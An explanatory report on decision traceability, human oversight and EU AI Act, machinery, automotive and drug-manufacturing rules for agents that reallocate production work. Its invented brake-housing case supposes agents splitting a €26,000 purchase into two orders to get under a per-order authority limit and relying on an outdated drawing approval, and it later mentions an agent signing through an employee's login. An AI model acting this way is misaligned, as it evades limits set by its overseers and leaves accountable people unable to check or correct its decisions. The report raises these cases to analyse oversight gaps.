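# Traceability and human oversight for multi-agent systems that reconfigure production and supply chains

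## What these systems do and what it means to trace their actions

Manufacturers with several machines, plants or suppliers must decide where the work for each order goes. Software has helped with that decision for decades, and a person has usually confirmed the result. Some companies now let software agents make and carry out such decisions during production. An agent here is software that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions in other systems. It may or may not contain a language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that divide work, negotiate with one another or pass tasks between them. One agent may represent a milling machine and another a supplier's free capacity. When a machine fails at night, the agents can find another place for its work within minutes, and the company may later have to explain a change that no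 employee saw.

### From the weekly plan to continuous replanning

Planning ordinarily starts with a customer order in the ERP (enterprise resource planning) system, which holds the company's orders, stock and accounts. The ERP system compares the order with the stock and, for whatever is missing, generates production orders for the company's own plants and purchase orders for its suppliers. Each production order has a routing, the sequence of machines, plants or suppliers through which a product passes. The routing for a cast metal part might be to receive the casting, mill the faces, drill, wash, measure and pack. Planners assign each step a machine and a time. The MES (manufacturing execution system), which directs and records production in the factory, then releases the jobs and builds up the as-built record of which material went through which machine, when, and with what result. Control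 Engineering's *Using integration standards in smart manufacturing* lists ISA-95, which covers the interface between company-wide systems and factory control, among the standards that link applications for production control, scheduling, inventory and quality.

Under this arrangement, a plan typically lasts for a shift or a week. If a machine breaks down, a planner calls the neighbouring cell, asks a supplier for a price, checks whether the customer has approved the alternative, and finds someone to sign if the cost is more than the planner can approve alone. This can take most of a day, but it leaves traces as a by-product, such as an email, a signature, or a colleague's memory of the call.

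Agents that replan continuously shorten the process to minutes and repeat it whenever conditions change. A reallocation is a change of routing, supplier, order or shipment while operations are running. A late truck, a worn tool or an urgent order can lead to one, and there may be many in a day. The MES still records the route each part took, but messages between programs have replaced the telephone calls and the signature.

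### The contract net protocol

A long-established pattern for such exchanges is the contract net protocol, from Smith's *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980). He designed it for networks of computers that solve problems together, and his worked example is a network of sensors that maps vehicle traffic. In a factory, the procedure would run as follows.

1. An agent with a task to place, called the manager, announces it. The announcement contains a brief description of the task, the conditions that a bidder must meet, the information that a bid must include, and a deadline.
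2. Every agent that receives the announcement checks whether it meets the conditions and ranks the task against others on offer. An idle agent can then bid, giving, say, its free hours and its price.
3. The manager ranks the bids as they come in. It can award the contract at once if a bid is good enough, or wait for the deadline. If nothing suitable has arrived by then, it can announce the task again.
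4. The winning bidder becomes the contractor. It does the work and reports to the manager, in stages or at the end.
5. A contractor may break its task into parts and announce those in turn, which makes it the manager of its own subcontractors. If a contractor fails, its manager can detect the failure and announce the work again.

The manager and contractor roles are temporary, and an agent can hold both at once. For example, the agent for a machining cell can be the contractor for an order while it is the manager for the washing step that follows.

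The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a consortium of companies and universities, made a lightly modified version of this protocol a standard (FIPA, 2002). The manager sends a call for proposals to *m* agents, and *n* of them answer, *j* with proposals and *i* = *n* − *j* with refusals. The manager accepts *l* of the proposals and rejects the other *k* = *j* − *l*. For example, a manager that calls on eight machines and suppliers might receive four proposals and two refusals, hear nothing from the remaining two, and accept two of the proposals. It may choose them for the lowest price, the earliest finish or a fair distribution of work. An accepted proposal commits the agent that made it, and the manager automatically rejects any proposal that arrives late.

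The protocol helps reviewers reconstruct an award because FIPA requires agents to tag every message in an interaction with a globally unique conversation identifier. A stored negotiation can then show who received the call, who offered what, and which offer won. Subcontracts are harder to trace. The manager of a one-to-many negotiation can keep the same identifier for its parts or issue new ones, and the standard explicitly leaves nested negotiations unaddressed. A reviewer who starts from the last subcontract may therefore have no dependable way back to the original order, unless the system's builders have added one.

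An earlier distributed computing system notarized contracts centrally. Smith dropped this step to reduce message traffic and keep the negotiation distributed. That was sensible for a sensor net, but it leaves the evidence scattered over many nodes. Smith also allowed a manager that already knows the right contractor to award the work directly, without an announcement. In that case, the log records the chosen contractor but no competing bids.

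The protocol also specifies only the form of the messages. The user decides their content, which Smith calls a difficult task. If the conditions for bidders omit "approved for the current drawing", a supplier with an outdated approval is eligible, and the work can go to the wrong firm even if every later step runs correctly.

### What language models add

Conventional industrial agents follow rules or optimise a stated objective, and need inputs in a fixed format. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews 88 publications on agents built around language models and related models, and describes how these agents can also interpret unstructured material, such as maintenance logs and instructions in ordinary language. Such an agent can act on a supplier's email saying "we could take 500 if the drawing comes tonight", whereas a contract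 net agent would need a bid with the quantity in its proper field.

A language-model agent can receive a goal ("keep the 18:00 delivery") and write its own list of subtasks, some of which no engineer foresaw. In Smith's experimental system, by contrast, each type of task had a template, and a user could specify the procedures for handling it. An agent that splits a goal into subtasks and hands them to other agents is called an orchestrator. The agents carry out these subtasks by calling tools, which means sending commands to other software, for example to query the stock in the ERP system, run a simulation or create a purchase order. The resulting purchase order can look exactly like one that a buyer typed in.

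These abilities make the reasons for a choice harder to recover. With a contract net, a reviewer who has the bids and the ranking rule can usually recompute the award. A language model's choice depends on its instructions, all the text it had received up to that point and the model version. Running the model again may not help, because it can behave differently across repeated runs. Henkel and colleagues include this problem under hallucination and instability, the second most frequent group of limitations they found in the literature. The information behind a choice is probably lost unless the system logs it when the agent acts.

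The two traditions have so far overlapped little. Only three of the 88 systems negotiated, and planning made up 6.5% of their purposes, compared with 35.6% in an earlier survey of conventional industrial agents. Most were prototypes. The review's search ended in September 2025, and language models have improved a great deal in the year since, so the shares may be different now. Henkel and colleagues suggest that the two types may be complementary. A language-model orchestrator could plausibly read the messages and split up the goal, while conventional agents for machines and suppliers submit the bids.

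### An invented example: the brake housings

The following case is invented. A manufacturer has 1,200 brake housings due at 18:00. At 02:10 the machining cell that makes them fails. By 02:14 agents have reallocated 700 housings to cell B, another of the company's cells, and 500 to an outside supplier, S2. They have placed the S2 work as two orders of €13,000 each. An authority limit is the value, scope or time beyond which an agent may not act without approval, and the night planner's limit is €20,000 per order. S2's approval covers an earlier revision of the drawing, and its castings come from another country.

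This may be an excellent result for delivery, but the details are troubling. Each order is €7,000 below the limit; together they come to €26,000, which is €6,000 above it. The split could have an innocent explanation, such as S2 quoting by batch. It is also possible that an agent first tried a single order, was blocked by the ERP system, and found that two smaller orders went through. The purchase orders would look the same in either case. As for the drawing, manufacturers normally have a change control procedure for assessing, approving and documenting a change to an approved process before using it, but nothing in the four minutes resembles one.

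Suppose a customer returns a cracked housing the following summer, or a customs officer asks about the castings. The question is then who made the decision and whether anyone could show it a year later. The night planner had the authority but may not have looked at the screen. An engineer wrote the rule for ranking bids, a buyer put S2 on the supplier list, and a manager set the limit per order instead of per night. They all contributed to the outcome, although none of them chose S2 for 500 housings.

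### Tracing the product and tracing the decision

Factories already keep extensive records, but these serve product traceability, which means being able to say where an item and its materials came from and what happened to them on the way. According to Doucet's *Traceability and ISO 9001:2015* (2019), the quality-management standard ISO 9000:2015 defines traceability in much this sense. The *traceability* entry from ISS, the Serbian standards body, defines it as the "ability to trace the history, application or location of an object", and its notes mention the origin of materials and parts, the processing history, and the location of the product after delivery.

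Current work on product traceability aims to connect such records across companies. *Supply Chain Traceability Principles* (Pease, Wallace and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes a chain of supply-chain events in time order. Others can verify the links cryptographically, and the chain has no central store. In slides on the earlier draft, NIST (2024) described a separate class of record for each kind of event and left industry and regulators to define the data in each record. Existing solutions are still often fragmented and specific to one sector, according to *Finalized Manufacturing Supply Chain Traceability Meta-Framework*, NIST's notice announcing the final report.

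Even a complete chain of this kind could show only that a given brake housing came from S2, from which lot of castings, and on what date. It would not normally show why the work went to S2. Pease and colleagues convert internal operating data into standardized events for sharing and let companies disclose what partners need while protecting sensitive information. A company would want to protect its reasons for preferring one supplier to another.

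Decision traceability means being able to say which agent did what, on what information and under whose authority. For the night in question, this would include the call for bids, the replies, S2's approval entry as the agent read it at the time, any attempt to place a single order, and the rule that allowed two. A decision record is the stored set of linked log entries that lets a reviewer reconstruct one such reallocation. It has to link to the product data, for example through the purchase order number. Otherwise the company might discover that an agent had relied on an outdated approval but be unable to tell which housings this affected.

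Establishing "under whose authority" an agent acted means identifying a person, which research on factory agents has not always done. *Towards trustworthy Cyber-physical Production Systems* proposes a framework that limits how far shop-floor agents may depart from the planned workflow and adjusts their permissions according to their behaviour. It observes that an agent generally has no "twinned" human to whom responsibility could pass, so it ties accountability to the agent's reliability. Reliability is a reasonable basis for deciding how much freedom to give an agent, but it is of little use to the customer with the cracked housing, who needs an accountable person, meaning the named human who granted the agent's authority and must answer for its use. The framework also assumes that planning and scheduling remain centralised, so it would not cover the orders to S2.

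### Three forms of oversight

People can oversee a reallocation in three ways. With prior approval, a person decides beforehand whether it goes ahead. With live supervision, a person can intervene while it is happening. With later review, a person examines it afterwards.

If prior approval had been required, the agents would have stopped at about 02:12 and put the plan to the night planner. To check it properly, the planner would have had to compare S2's approval with the current drawing, ask about the castings and add up the orders. This might have taken the process from four minutes to an hour. The delivery was almost sixteen hours away, so there may have been time for this, depending on how long S2 needs for 500 housings. An approval given in ten seconds would have recorded who approved the plan but done little to check it.

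Live supervision requires a way to stop the agents all the way down the chain. In Smith's contract net protocol, a contractor that receives a termination message is supposed to end the contract and all outstanding subcontracts. FIPA's version allows the contractor to reply that the cancellation has failed, and the standard does not deal with the effects of cancelling an action. Once S2 has cut a casting to the wrong revision, cancelling the contract will not restore it, so the planner's real opportunity to stop the job is between the award and the first cut.

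Later review can cover any number of reallocations, however quickly agents make them, but it comes too late for the housings already made, and its quality is limited by that of the decision record. Companies can combine the three. Henkel and colleagues found proposals for human review gates and for confidence thresholds that shift with the situation, though human oversight accounted for only 7 of the 98 suggestions for future work that they counted. In the simplest combination, agents act alone below an authority limit, subject to later review, and wait for approval above it. The brake-housing company had such a limit, but it applied to each order separately, so whether the S2 work needed approval or only later review depended on how many orders the agents split it into.

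## Which of these agents the EU AI Act covers, and what it then requires

The company in the brake-housing case chose its own authority limit. In the European Union, whether the law also required it to log the agents' messages or have someone supervise them depends first on the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The Act's strictest duties, including logging and human oversight, apply to categories of AI system it calls high-risk. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) redrew some of those categories and postponed the duties. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, consolidates the Act with these changes. Under the amended text, an agent that only moves orders between machines and suppliers is probably not covered by the logging and oversight duties. Agents that are covered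 will not have to comply before December 2027.

### When an agent counts as an AI system

The Act regulates AI systems and does not define "agent". Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) argues that an agent that plans and calls tools meets every element of this definition.

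That is convincing for an orchestrator with a language model inside. A contract net agent that gives each job to the lowest eligible bidder is a harder case, because it applies a fixed rule and arguably infers nothing. An agent that searches for a good schedule is more likely to count as an AI system. The July amendments added Annex XIV, a list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems. One code covers AI systems based on search and optimisation. Another covers emerging technologies "including Agentic AI", so the term now appears in the Act, but without a definition.

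The Act assigns these duties to two roles, the provider and the deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. A manufacturer that commissions agents for its own factory and runs them under its own name is both provider and deployer.

### Safety components of machines and other products

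Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, or the product itself, and that product is covered by an EU product law listed in Annex I and needs a third-party conformity assessment. In this assessment, an independent body checks the product before sale.

The July amendments narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Previously, a component qualified if it fulfilled a safety function or if its failure endangered people or property. Both criteria remain, but the first now covers only components meant to prevent or reduce dangers to people or property. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation, quality control and other listed purposes, but Article 6(1b) brings back any whose failure would endanger health and safety. According to a recital in the amending regulation, the provider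 determines the intended purpose, and building an AI system into a regulated product does not in itself give it a safety function. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), another law firm's reading, also describes a narrower test with an exception for dangerous failures.

The brake-housing agents are probably not high-risk under Article 6(1). Their purpose is to keep a delivery date, which is performance optimisation. Article 6(1) also requires the AI system to be a safety component of a product, and the agents are not part of the car; they chose who would make one of its parts. Their failure could still endanger health and safety, since a housing made to an outdated drawing may crack and a car may then fail to brake. Article 6(1b), taken alone, is wide enough to cover this, and the Act does not expressly rule out classifying the agents as high-risk on that ground. Article 6(5) obliges the Commission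 to publish guidelines with examples of systems that are and are not high-risk, and an example from production planning would help.

The answer changes if the agents reconfigure the machines themselves. Suppose an agent moves work to cell B, raises a robot's speed and shrinks the zone in which a scanner stops the robot. A mistake could then injure an operator. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, gives anti-collision devices and vision systems that detect humans as examples of AI that affects a machine's safety. An agent that can change the settings of such devices could fall into the same category even if its provider sold it as a scheduler, because Article 6(1b) depends on the consequences of failure. Blocking the agents' access to safety settings therefore protects operators and keeps the legal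 position clear.

Even then, most of the AI Act would not apply directly. The July amendments moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of Annex I. Under Article 2(2), only the classification rule in Article 6(1), a provision on real-world testing and the Act's final provisions apply to high-risk systems in Section B products. The articles on logs and oversight are excluded, so for machinery these requirements have to come through the Machinery Regulation.

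Section A still covers pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, which matters to process plants. If an agent moved batches between reactors and also controlled their pressure protection, it could face the full set of duties. The Commission may limit these where a product law already gives equivalent protection, and it must specify the cases by 2 August 2027. (Orrick gives 2028, but the date in Article 2(13) is 2027.)

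### Critical infrastructure

Annex III adds categories that do not depend on product law. One covers safety components used in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A factory making brake housings belongs to none of these sectors. Redirecting a company's own lorries also seems to fall outside this category, because it does not involve managing road traffic.

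Electricity is a closer case. An agent that shifts furnace work to another plant when power is expensive affects demand on the grid, but its purpose is to save money. If a grid operator relied on the same agent to shed load in an emergency, the agent's purpose would include keeping the supply safe, and it could well be high-risk. The exclusion for performance optimisation applies here too, because Article 6(1a) covers the whole Act.

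### Allocating work to people

Worker management is the most likely reason for a reallocating agent to be classed as high-risk. Point 4(b) of Annex III includes AI systems meant for assigning work according to how individuals behave or their "personal traits or characteristics", as well as systems for tracking and assessing workers' performance and conduct.

When the agents moved 700 housings to cell B at 02:14, they also changed what the people there would do for the rest of the night. They chose cell B because it had free hours, which is not a fact about any individual. If cell B's agent included an expected scrap rate in its bid, calculated from the record of the operator on shift, the system would be assigning work based on how that person had worked in the past, and would come within point 4(b). An engineer could easily add such an input to improve the forecast without thinking of it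 as personnel management. It is less clear whether assigning work by certificate is covered, because a welding certificate looks more like a qualification than a personal trait, but the Act defines neither term.

Article 6(3) exempts systems in Annex III that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which includes using personal data to predict performance at work, so a scrap forecast for a particular operator would appear to count as profiling. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons and register the system.

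A manufacturer can also move an agent into this category after buying it. Under Article 25, a deployer that changes the intended purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. With a language-model agent, the change may be one sentence in its instructions, such as "prefer operators with low scrap". The amended article requires the original provider to hand over documentation, disclose known failure modes and give technical access, unless it has clearly specified that the system must not become high-risk. Vendors have an obvious incentive to put such a clause in their terms, which could leave the manufacturer as the legal provider of a system it cannot document.

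### What remains for an agent that only moves orders

An agent that ranks machines and suppliers by price, capacity and delivery time, and has no access to safety settings or personal records, would fall outside all these categories. Little of the Act then applies to it. Article 4 requires providers and deployers to take measures that support AI literacy among staff. Before July they had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy "to their best extent", but the new text states that they need not guarantee any particular level.

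Article 50 requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It could apply if an agent emailed a salesperson at S2, the outside supplier, but not if two programs exchanged bids. The Act also provides for voluntary codes of conduct, through which companies can apply the high-risk requirements to other systems.

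None of this requires the company to record a bid, keep a message or appoint a supervisor. Under the AI Act, it could have deleted the whole negotiation with S2 the next morning. Quality and customs rules impose separate record-keeping duties.

This result is defensible because the Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights, and a split purchase order mainly threatens the company's budget. The recital on safety components justifies the narrower definition on the same grounds, stating that the old one risked classifying systems as high-risk when their risk did not justify it. The reasoning is weaker for the drawing revision, because an agent that optimises delivery can cause a dangerous defect through an ordinary purchasing decision, which the classification rules leave to product law.

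### What high-risk status requires

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. It must be able to record events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. The logging must provide a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system.

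For remote biometric identification, the same article requires logs to record the start and end of each use, the database consulted, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. It contains no comparable list for worker-allocation agents. A provider might reasonably conclude that it must log each assignment and any errors, yet omit the losing bids, the messages between agents and the limit under which the agent acted, all of which are central to tracing a decision. Technical standards now in preparation may fill some of the gap.

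Article 14 deals with oversight. Providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to this must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
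- intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

Article 14 mostly requires live supervision. It does not require a person to approve each action in advance, except that two people must normally confirm a remote biometric identification match before anyone acts on it. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the level of autonomy and the context, so a provider could require prior approval for the most serious reallocations and let the system make the rest without it.

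The power to reverse or stop is hard to provide in a multi-agent system. If a supervisor halts the orchestrator, a subcontractor's agent in another company may carry on with a job it has already accepted. A cancellation may come too late, as with the castings at S2. A provider that took Article 14 seriously would probably have to build in a delay between awarding a job and executing it, or keep a list of outstanding subcontracts so that the supervisor can stop them one by one.

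Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk, and inform workers and their representatives before using it at the workplace. To oversee the agents, the night planner would therefore need, besides a login, training in the agents' weaknesses, the power to stop them, and presumably enough time away from other work to watch them.

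The person assigned to supervise the agents may not be the accountable person who granted their authority. Article 17 comes closer to addressing this accountability by requiring the provider's quality management system to set out the responsibilities of management and staff, but it does not require logs to link any reallocation to one of them.

Log retention is the Act's plainest weakness. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep automatically generated logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 18 requires technical documentation to remain available for ten years. If a housing cracks the following summer, the company may still have a full description of the system but no record of what it did that night. A manufacturer of parts with a long service life may well need to keep logs longer to meet the "appropriate" standard,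 but six months is the only figure the Act gives for logs. The duty also covers only logs that the provider or deployer controls, and the supplier and the vendor of the language model may hold parts of the trail that the deployer never had.

### Machinery and its own logging duties

The EU Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Annex III contains two logging requirements for control systems. Machinery must allow a tracing log of interventions and of the versions of safety software uploaded after sale, for five years after each upload. For software-based safety systems with self-evolving behaviour, it must also allow data on safety-related decisions to be recorded and kept for one year. Both records are only for demonstrating conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request.

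These periods are longer than the AI Act's minimum, but the records cover less. If an agent changed a robot's protective zone, the software log might show the new version and the safety record might show why the robot did or did not stop. Neither would include the agent's reason for moving the work to that cell.

The Machinery Regulation does not yet contain the requirements specific to high-risk AI. The European Union's July amendments oblige the Commission to add them through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. These acts must reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, which include the articles on logging and oversight, as well as Articles 17 (quality management), 19 (log retention), 72 (monitoring after sale) and 73 (incident reports). EUROGIP notes that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

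Article 26 is not on the list, so a factory using a machine with AI inside would have no duty from this source, as deployer, to appoint a competent supervisor or keep logs, even though the manufacturer would have to make it possible to supervise the AI. Article 19 is on the list, but it requires providers to keep only the logs under their control, and a machine's logs may be on the customer's servers. General workplace-safety law will cover part of this, since employers must train people who use dangerous equipment, but it is unlikely to specify what happens to an agent's logs.

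### When the duties begin

The original AI Act would have applied the high-risk duties to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. The amendments postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| What the agent does | Source of logging and oversight duties | From |
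|---|---|---|
| Moves orders by price, capacity and delivery time | None in the AI Act | – |
| Assigns jobs by operators' individual records | AI Act, Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Acts as a safety component in electricity supply | AI Act, Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Acts as a safety component of pressure equipment | AI Act, Annex I, Section A | 2 August 2028 |
| Acts as a safety component of a machine | Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027; AI-specific requirements by 2 August 2028 |

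Article 111 also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the relevant date, unless the system's design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) A company that starts using a worker-allocation agent in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for as long as the agent's design stays the same. The exemption may not last long for an agent built on a language model, since vendors often replace their models. The Act does not specify whether putting a new model behind the same instructions is a significant change of design, but in many cases that would be hard to deny.

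### Runtime drift as a substantial modification

An agent's behaviour can also change without a new model. The agent may store notes on past jobs, learn from feedback or begin to use its tools differently. Nannini and colleagues call this runtime behavioural drift, and they conclude that high-risk agentic systems with untraceable drift "cannot currently satisfy the essential requirements of the AI Act".

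The legal basis is Article 3(23), which defines a substantial modification as a change made after the system has gone on the market or into service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the purpose for which it was assessed. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment under Article 43(4), and a deployer that makes one takes over the provider's duties. For systems that continue to learn, changes do not count if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The provider therefore has to state how far the agent may adapt and later be able to show that it stayed within that range, which is impossible if the agent's changes cannot be traced.

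Suppose an agent assigns jobs partly by operators' records, which makes it high-risk. Over a winter it stores notes on its own results, including a recommendation to give simple parts to the night shift at cell B. By spring, two operators receive almost nothing but simple parts, although nobody has changed the model or its instructions.

The provider could argue that the system has only received new input and has not changed, which is plausible for a single message from a supplier but less so for notes that persist and affect every later assignment. It could also argue that it foresaw the change. Annex IV requires a detailed description of predetermined changes and of the technical means that keep the system compliant, so a statement that the agent "may learn from experience" would hardly be enough. The provider's best argument is that the change does not affect compliance. If the notes only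 make the forecasts more accurate and create no new bias or risk, even a large change in behaviour does not meet the definition.

Drift alone, then, is not a substantial modification, and the conclusion depends heavily on the word "untraceable". Article 12 offers a more direct route to the same conclusion, because it requires logs that help to identify situations that may result in a substantial modification. If nobody can reconstruct how the notes changed the assignments, the system fails Article 12 whether or not it has been substantially modified under Article 3(23). A provider could answer this objection well if it had kept each version of the instructions, stored notes, tools and model. In this narrower form, the argument of Nannini and colleagues seems right.

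The Act also does not settle where one AI system ends and another begins, which is a problem for multi-agent systems. If the whole network is one system, the provider has to foresee each new supplier's agent as a change to it. But the network's behaviour can change a great deal without any individual system changing if every agent is a separate system.

An agent that began outside the Act could also drift into doing what Annex III describes, for example if a machine scheduler came to favour particular operators. Classification depends on the intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, so the agent's behaviour alone would probably not make it high-risk. A company that noticed the drift and let it continue would be in a weaker position. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start by listing the agent's external actions,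 data flows, connected systems and affected people, which is a sensible way to find such cases.

The April 2026 paper is based on the amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, so the July text has made parts of it out of date. It describes the essential requirements in Articles 9 to 17 as fixed, but the amendments have since changed Articles 10, 11 and 17, and the Commission can now limit several of the requirements for products in Section A. For machinery, the requirements will be introduced through the delegated acts. The paper's use of "currently" could also mislead, because a system that fails the requirements breaks no rule until they apply. The core of the argument still holds because the definition of substantial modification and the text of Articles 12 and 14 did not change.

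### Whether the Act suits agents

Critics reviewed by Nannini and colleagues argue that the Act assumes discrete technical products, stable risks and fixed roles, while agents adapt, delegate and act through chains of tools. The Future Society, a policy organisation, concluded that the technical standards under development would probably not fully address the risks from agents. As of early 2026, the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising AI, had published no guidance on agents, tool use or changes in behaviour during operation.

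Nannini and colleagues reply that the legislature deliberately left out a definition so that the law would not need revision with every new design. They argue that the existing framework already addresses the risks of agents in principle, but that providers lack a method for applying it. Parts of the Act support them. Article 14 ties oversight to the level of autonomy, and Article 3(13) includes interaction with other AI systems in its definition of foreseeable misuse.

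For reallocation, the Act's duties can fit a single agent with one provider, one deployer and a complete log, but they fit a chain of companies badly. Each company has to keep only the logs it controls, and no one has to combine them. A legal definition of "agent" would not fix this, nor would it make the brake-housing agents high-risk, because their purpose puts them outside that group.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. Unlike the EU AI Act, it addresses agents specifically and does not depend on a high-risk category. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data in advance, define checkpoints that require a person's approval, and apply technical controls throughout the agent's life. This advice bears directly on the brake-housing company's problem, including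 whether a second order to the same supplier within minutes should be referred to a person. The framework is voluntary, however, so the company could have ignored it without penalty.

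## Production, quality and trade rules that assume an approved set-up

The rules that most affect the brake-housing agents are older than the AI Act and do not mention agents. They come from carmakers, medicines regulators, safety agencies, customs authorities and auditors. Under most of them, someone approves a set-up (a process, site, supplier or payment), and the company can then repeat it as often as it likes. Changing the set-up requires a new assessment, which can take from an hour to several months. Whether a four-minute reallocation complies with such a rule depends on exactly what the approval covers.

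### Car and aircraft parts

Carmakers commonly require their suppliers to be certified under IATF 16949, the 2016 quality-management standard of the International Automotive Task Force (IATF), a group of carmakers and trade associations. IATF (2024) lists the "sanctioned interpretations" that have since changed the standard, and auditors can cite a company for failing to meet one.

The standard requires suppliers to follow their customer's procedure for approving parts. In the widely used production part approval process, the supplier makes a trial run, normally of at least 300 parts, on the production equipment and measures the results. A named representative of the supplier signs a warrant, and the customer approves the part, gives interim approval or rejects it. The process usually takes weeks, or months if the part needs new tools. The approval covers a part made to a particular drawing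 revision, with particular tools, at a particular site.

If the supplier later wants to move production to another plant or use a new subcontractor, it has to notify the customer, who may ask for a new approval. IATF 16949 also requires the customer's permission before further processing whenever the product or process differs from the approved one. Moving work to an unapproved machine without that permission therefore breaks the rule as soon as processing starts, even if every part is free of defects. If the company outsources the work, it is still responsible for the conformity of the products, according to the interpretation reproduced in *Updates to IATF 16949 standard rules May 2022* (2022) by DQS, a certification body.

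Individual carmakers add their own requirements. *Appendix D Daimler CSR*, which the large parts manufacturer Motherson publishes for its suppliers, has separate entries for control of changes and customer notification. Motherson's *Appendix W McLaren CSR* has entries for product approval and record retention. Carmakers also revise their requirements, as IVECO did in November 2025 according to IATF's *Latest News*. An agent that moves parts for two customers between the same two machines may therefore need the current versions of two sets of rules.

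IATF 16949 requires companies to have contingency plans for emergencies such as the failure of key equipment, and to record who authorized each revision of a plan. When production restarts after an emergency stop that bypassed the regular shutdown procedure, they must also check that products still meet the customer's specifications. A plan that named S2 as a fallback would be good evidence that somebody had considered S2 beforehand. But the required record of who authorized the plan would not show who invoked it at 02:14.

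Aerospace manufacturers use first-article inspection, usually under the standard AS9102. The supplier checks every characteristic of a part from the first production run against the drawing, and a named person signs the report. The inspection can take from a few hours to several weeks. The supplier repeats it, at least for the affected characteristics, after a change of manufacturing source, location, process or tooling, among other things. The inspection needs a finished part, so agents could move the work immediately if the company held the new parts until someone had inspected the first one. Contracts that require advance notice of a move would still prevent an immediate move.

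### Medicines

Regulators of medicines sort changes by risk. eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* sets out the US rule for drugs with an approved new drug application, the file on which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) bases its approval. A change with substantial potential to harm the drug's quality needs FDA approval before the company distributes anything made with it, and the agency aims to decide most such cases within four months. For a change with moderate potential, the company notifies FDA and normally waits 30 days. For a change with minimal potential, the company can make the change and describe it in its next annual report. Replacing equipment with equipment of the same design and operating principles generally counts as a minimal-potential change.

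These waiting periods apply to distribution, so they leave more room for fast reallocation than the automotive rule does. Agents could move a batch to another line within minutes, and the company could keep it in its warehouse until the assessment, notice or approval was complete. The company must assess the effects of even a minor manufacturing change before distributing the product. For biologics such as vaccines, eCFR's *Changes to an approved application* requires companies to report changes in "responsible personnel". Handing a named person's decisions to an agent could therefore itself be a reportable change.

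Splitting a drug batch is also more serious than splitting an order for brake housings. eCFR's *Master production and control records* requires a master record for each drug product, "including each batch size thereof". If agents split a batch between two lines, the company would need a master record for each new size.

eCFR's *Batch production and control records* requires batch records to identify the major equipment and lines used, and the people who performed and who supervised or checked each significant step. When automated equipment performs a step, the record must identify the person who checked it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Production record review* (2019) requires the quality unit to review and approve the records. The records could still omit the person who chose the line, because the rule on batch records covers steps in manufacturing, processing, packing and holding,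 and it is not obvious that scheduling is one of them. A batch record could show that line 4 filled the vials and that a certain operator checked the filling, but not why the work went to line 4.

A related problem arose when manufacturers asked how to identify the "person" performing a step if it was a computer. FDA's *Computerized Drug Processing; Identification of "Persons" on Batch Production and Control Records* (1982) accepted a computerized system if the manufacturer documented the program and its checks, validated its performance, and recorded specific checks of the initial step, any branching steps and the final step. The manufacturer also had to show that the computer examined the same conditions as a human would, at least as accurately. A reallocation looks very much like a branching step, so under this policy the batch record would include it. But the policy predates a 2008 amendment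 of the rule, which now requires a named human checker. It also assumes that the manufacturer can validate the program, which is much harder when an agent writes its own list of subtasks.

The US rules on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, require time-stamped audit trails. Each electronic signature must belong to one individual, and the signed record must show the signer's name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review or approval. An agent can create a record but cannot sign it as the approver. If an agent signed through an employee's login, the record would show approval by an employee who had not made the decision.

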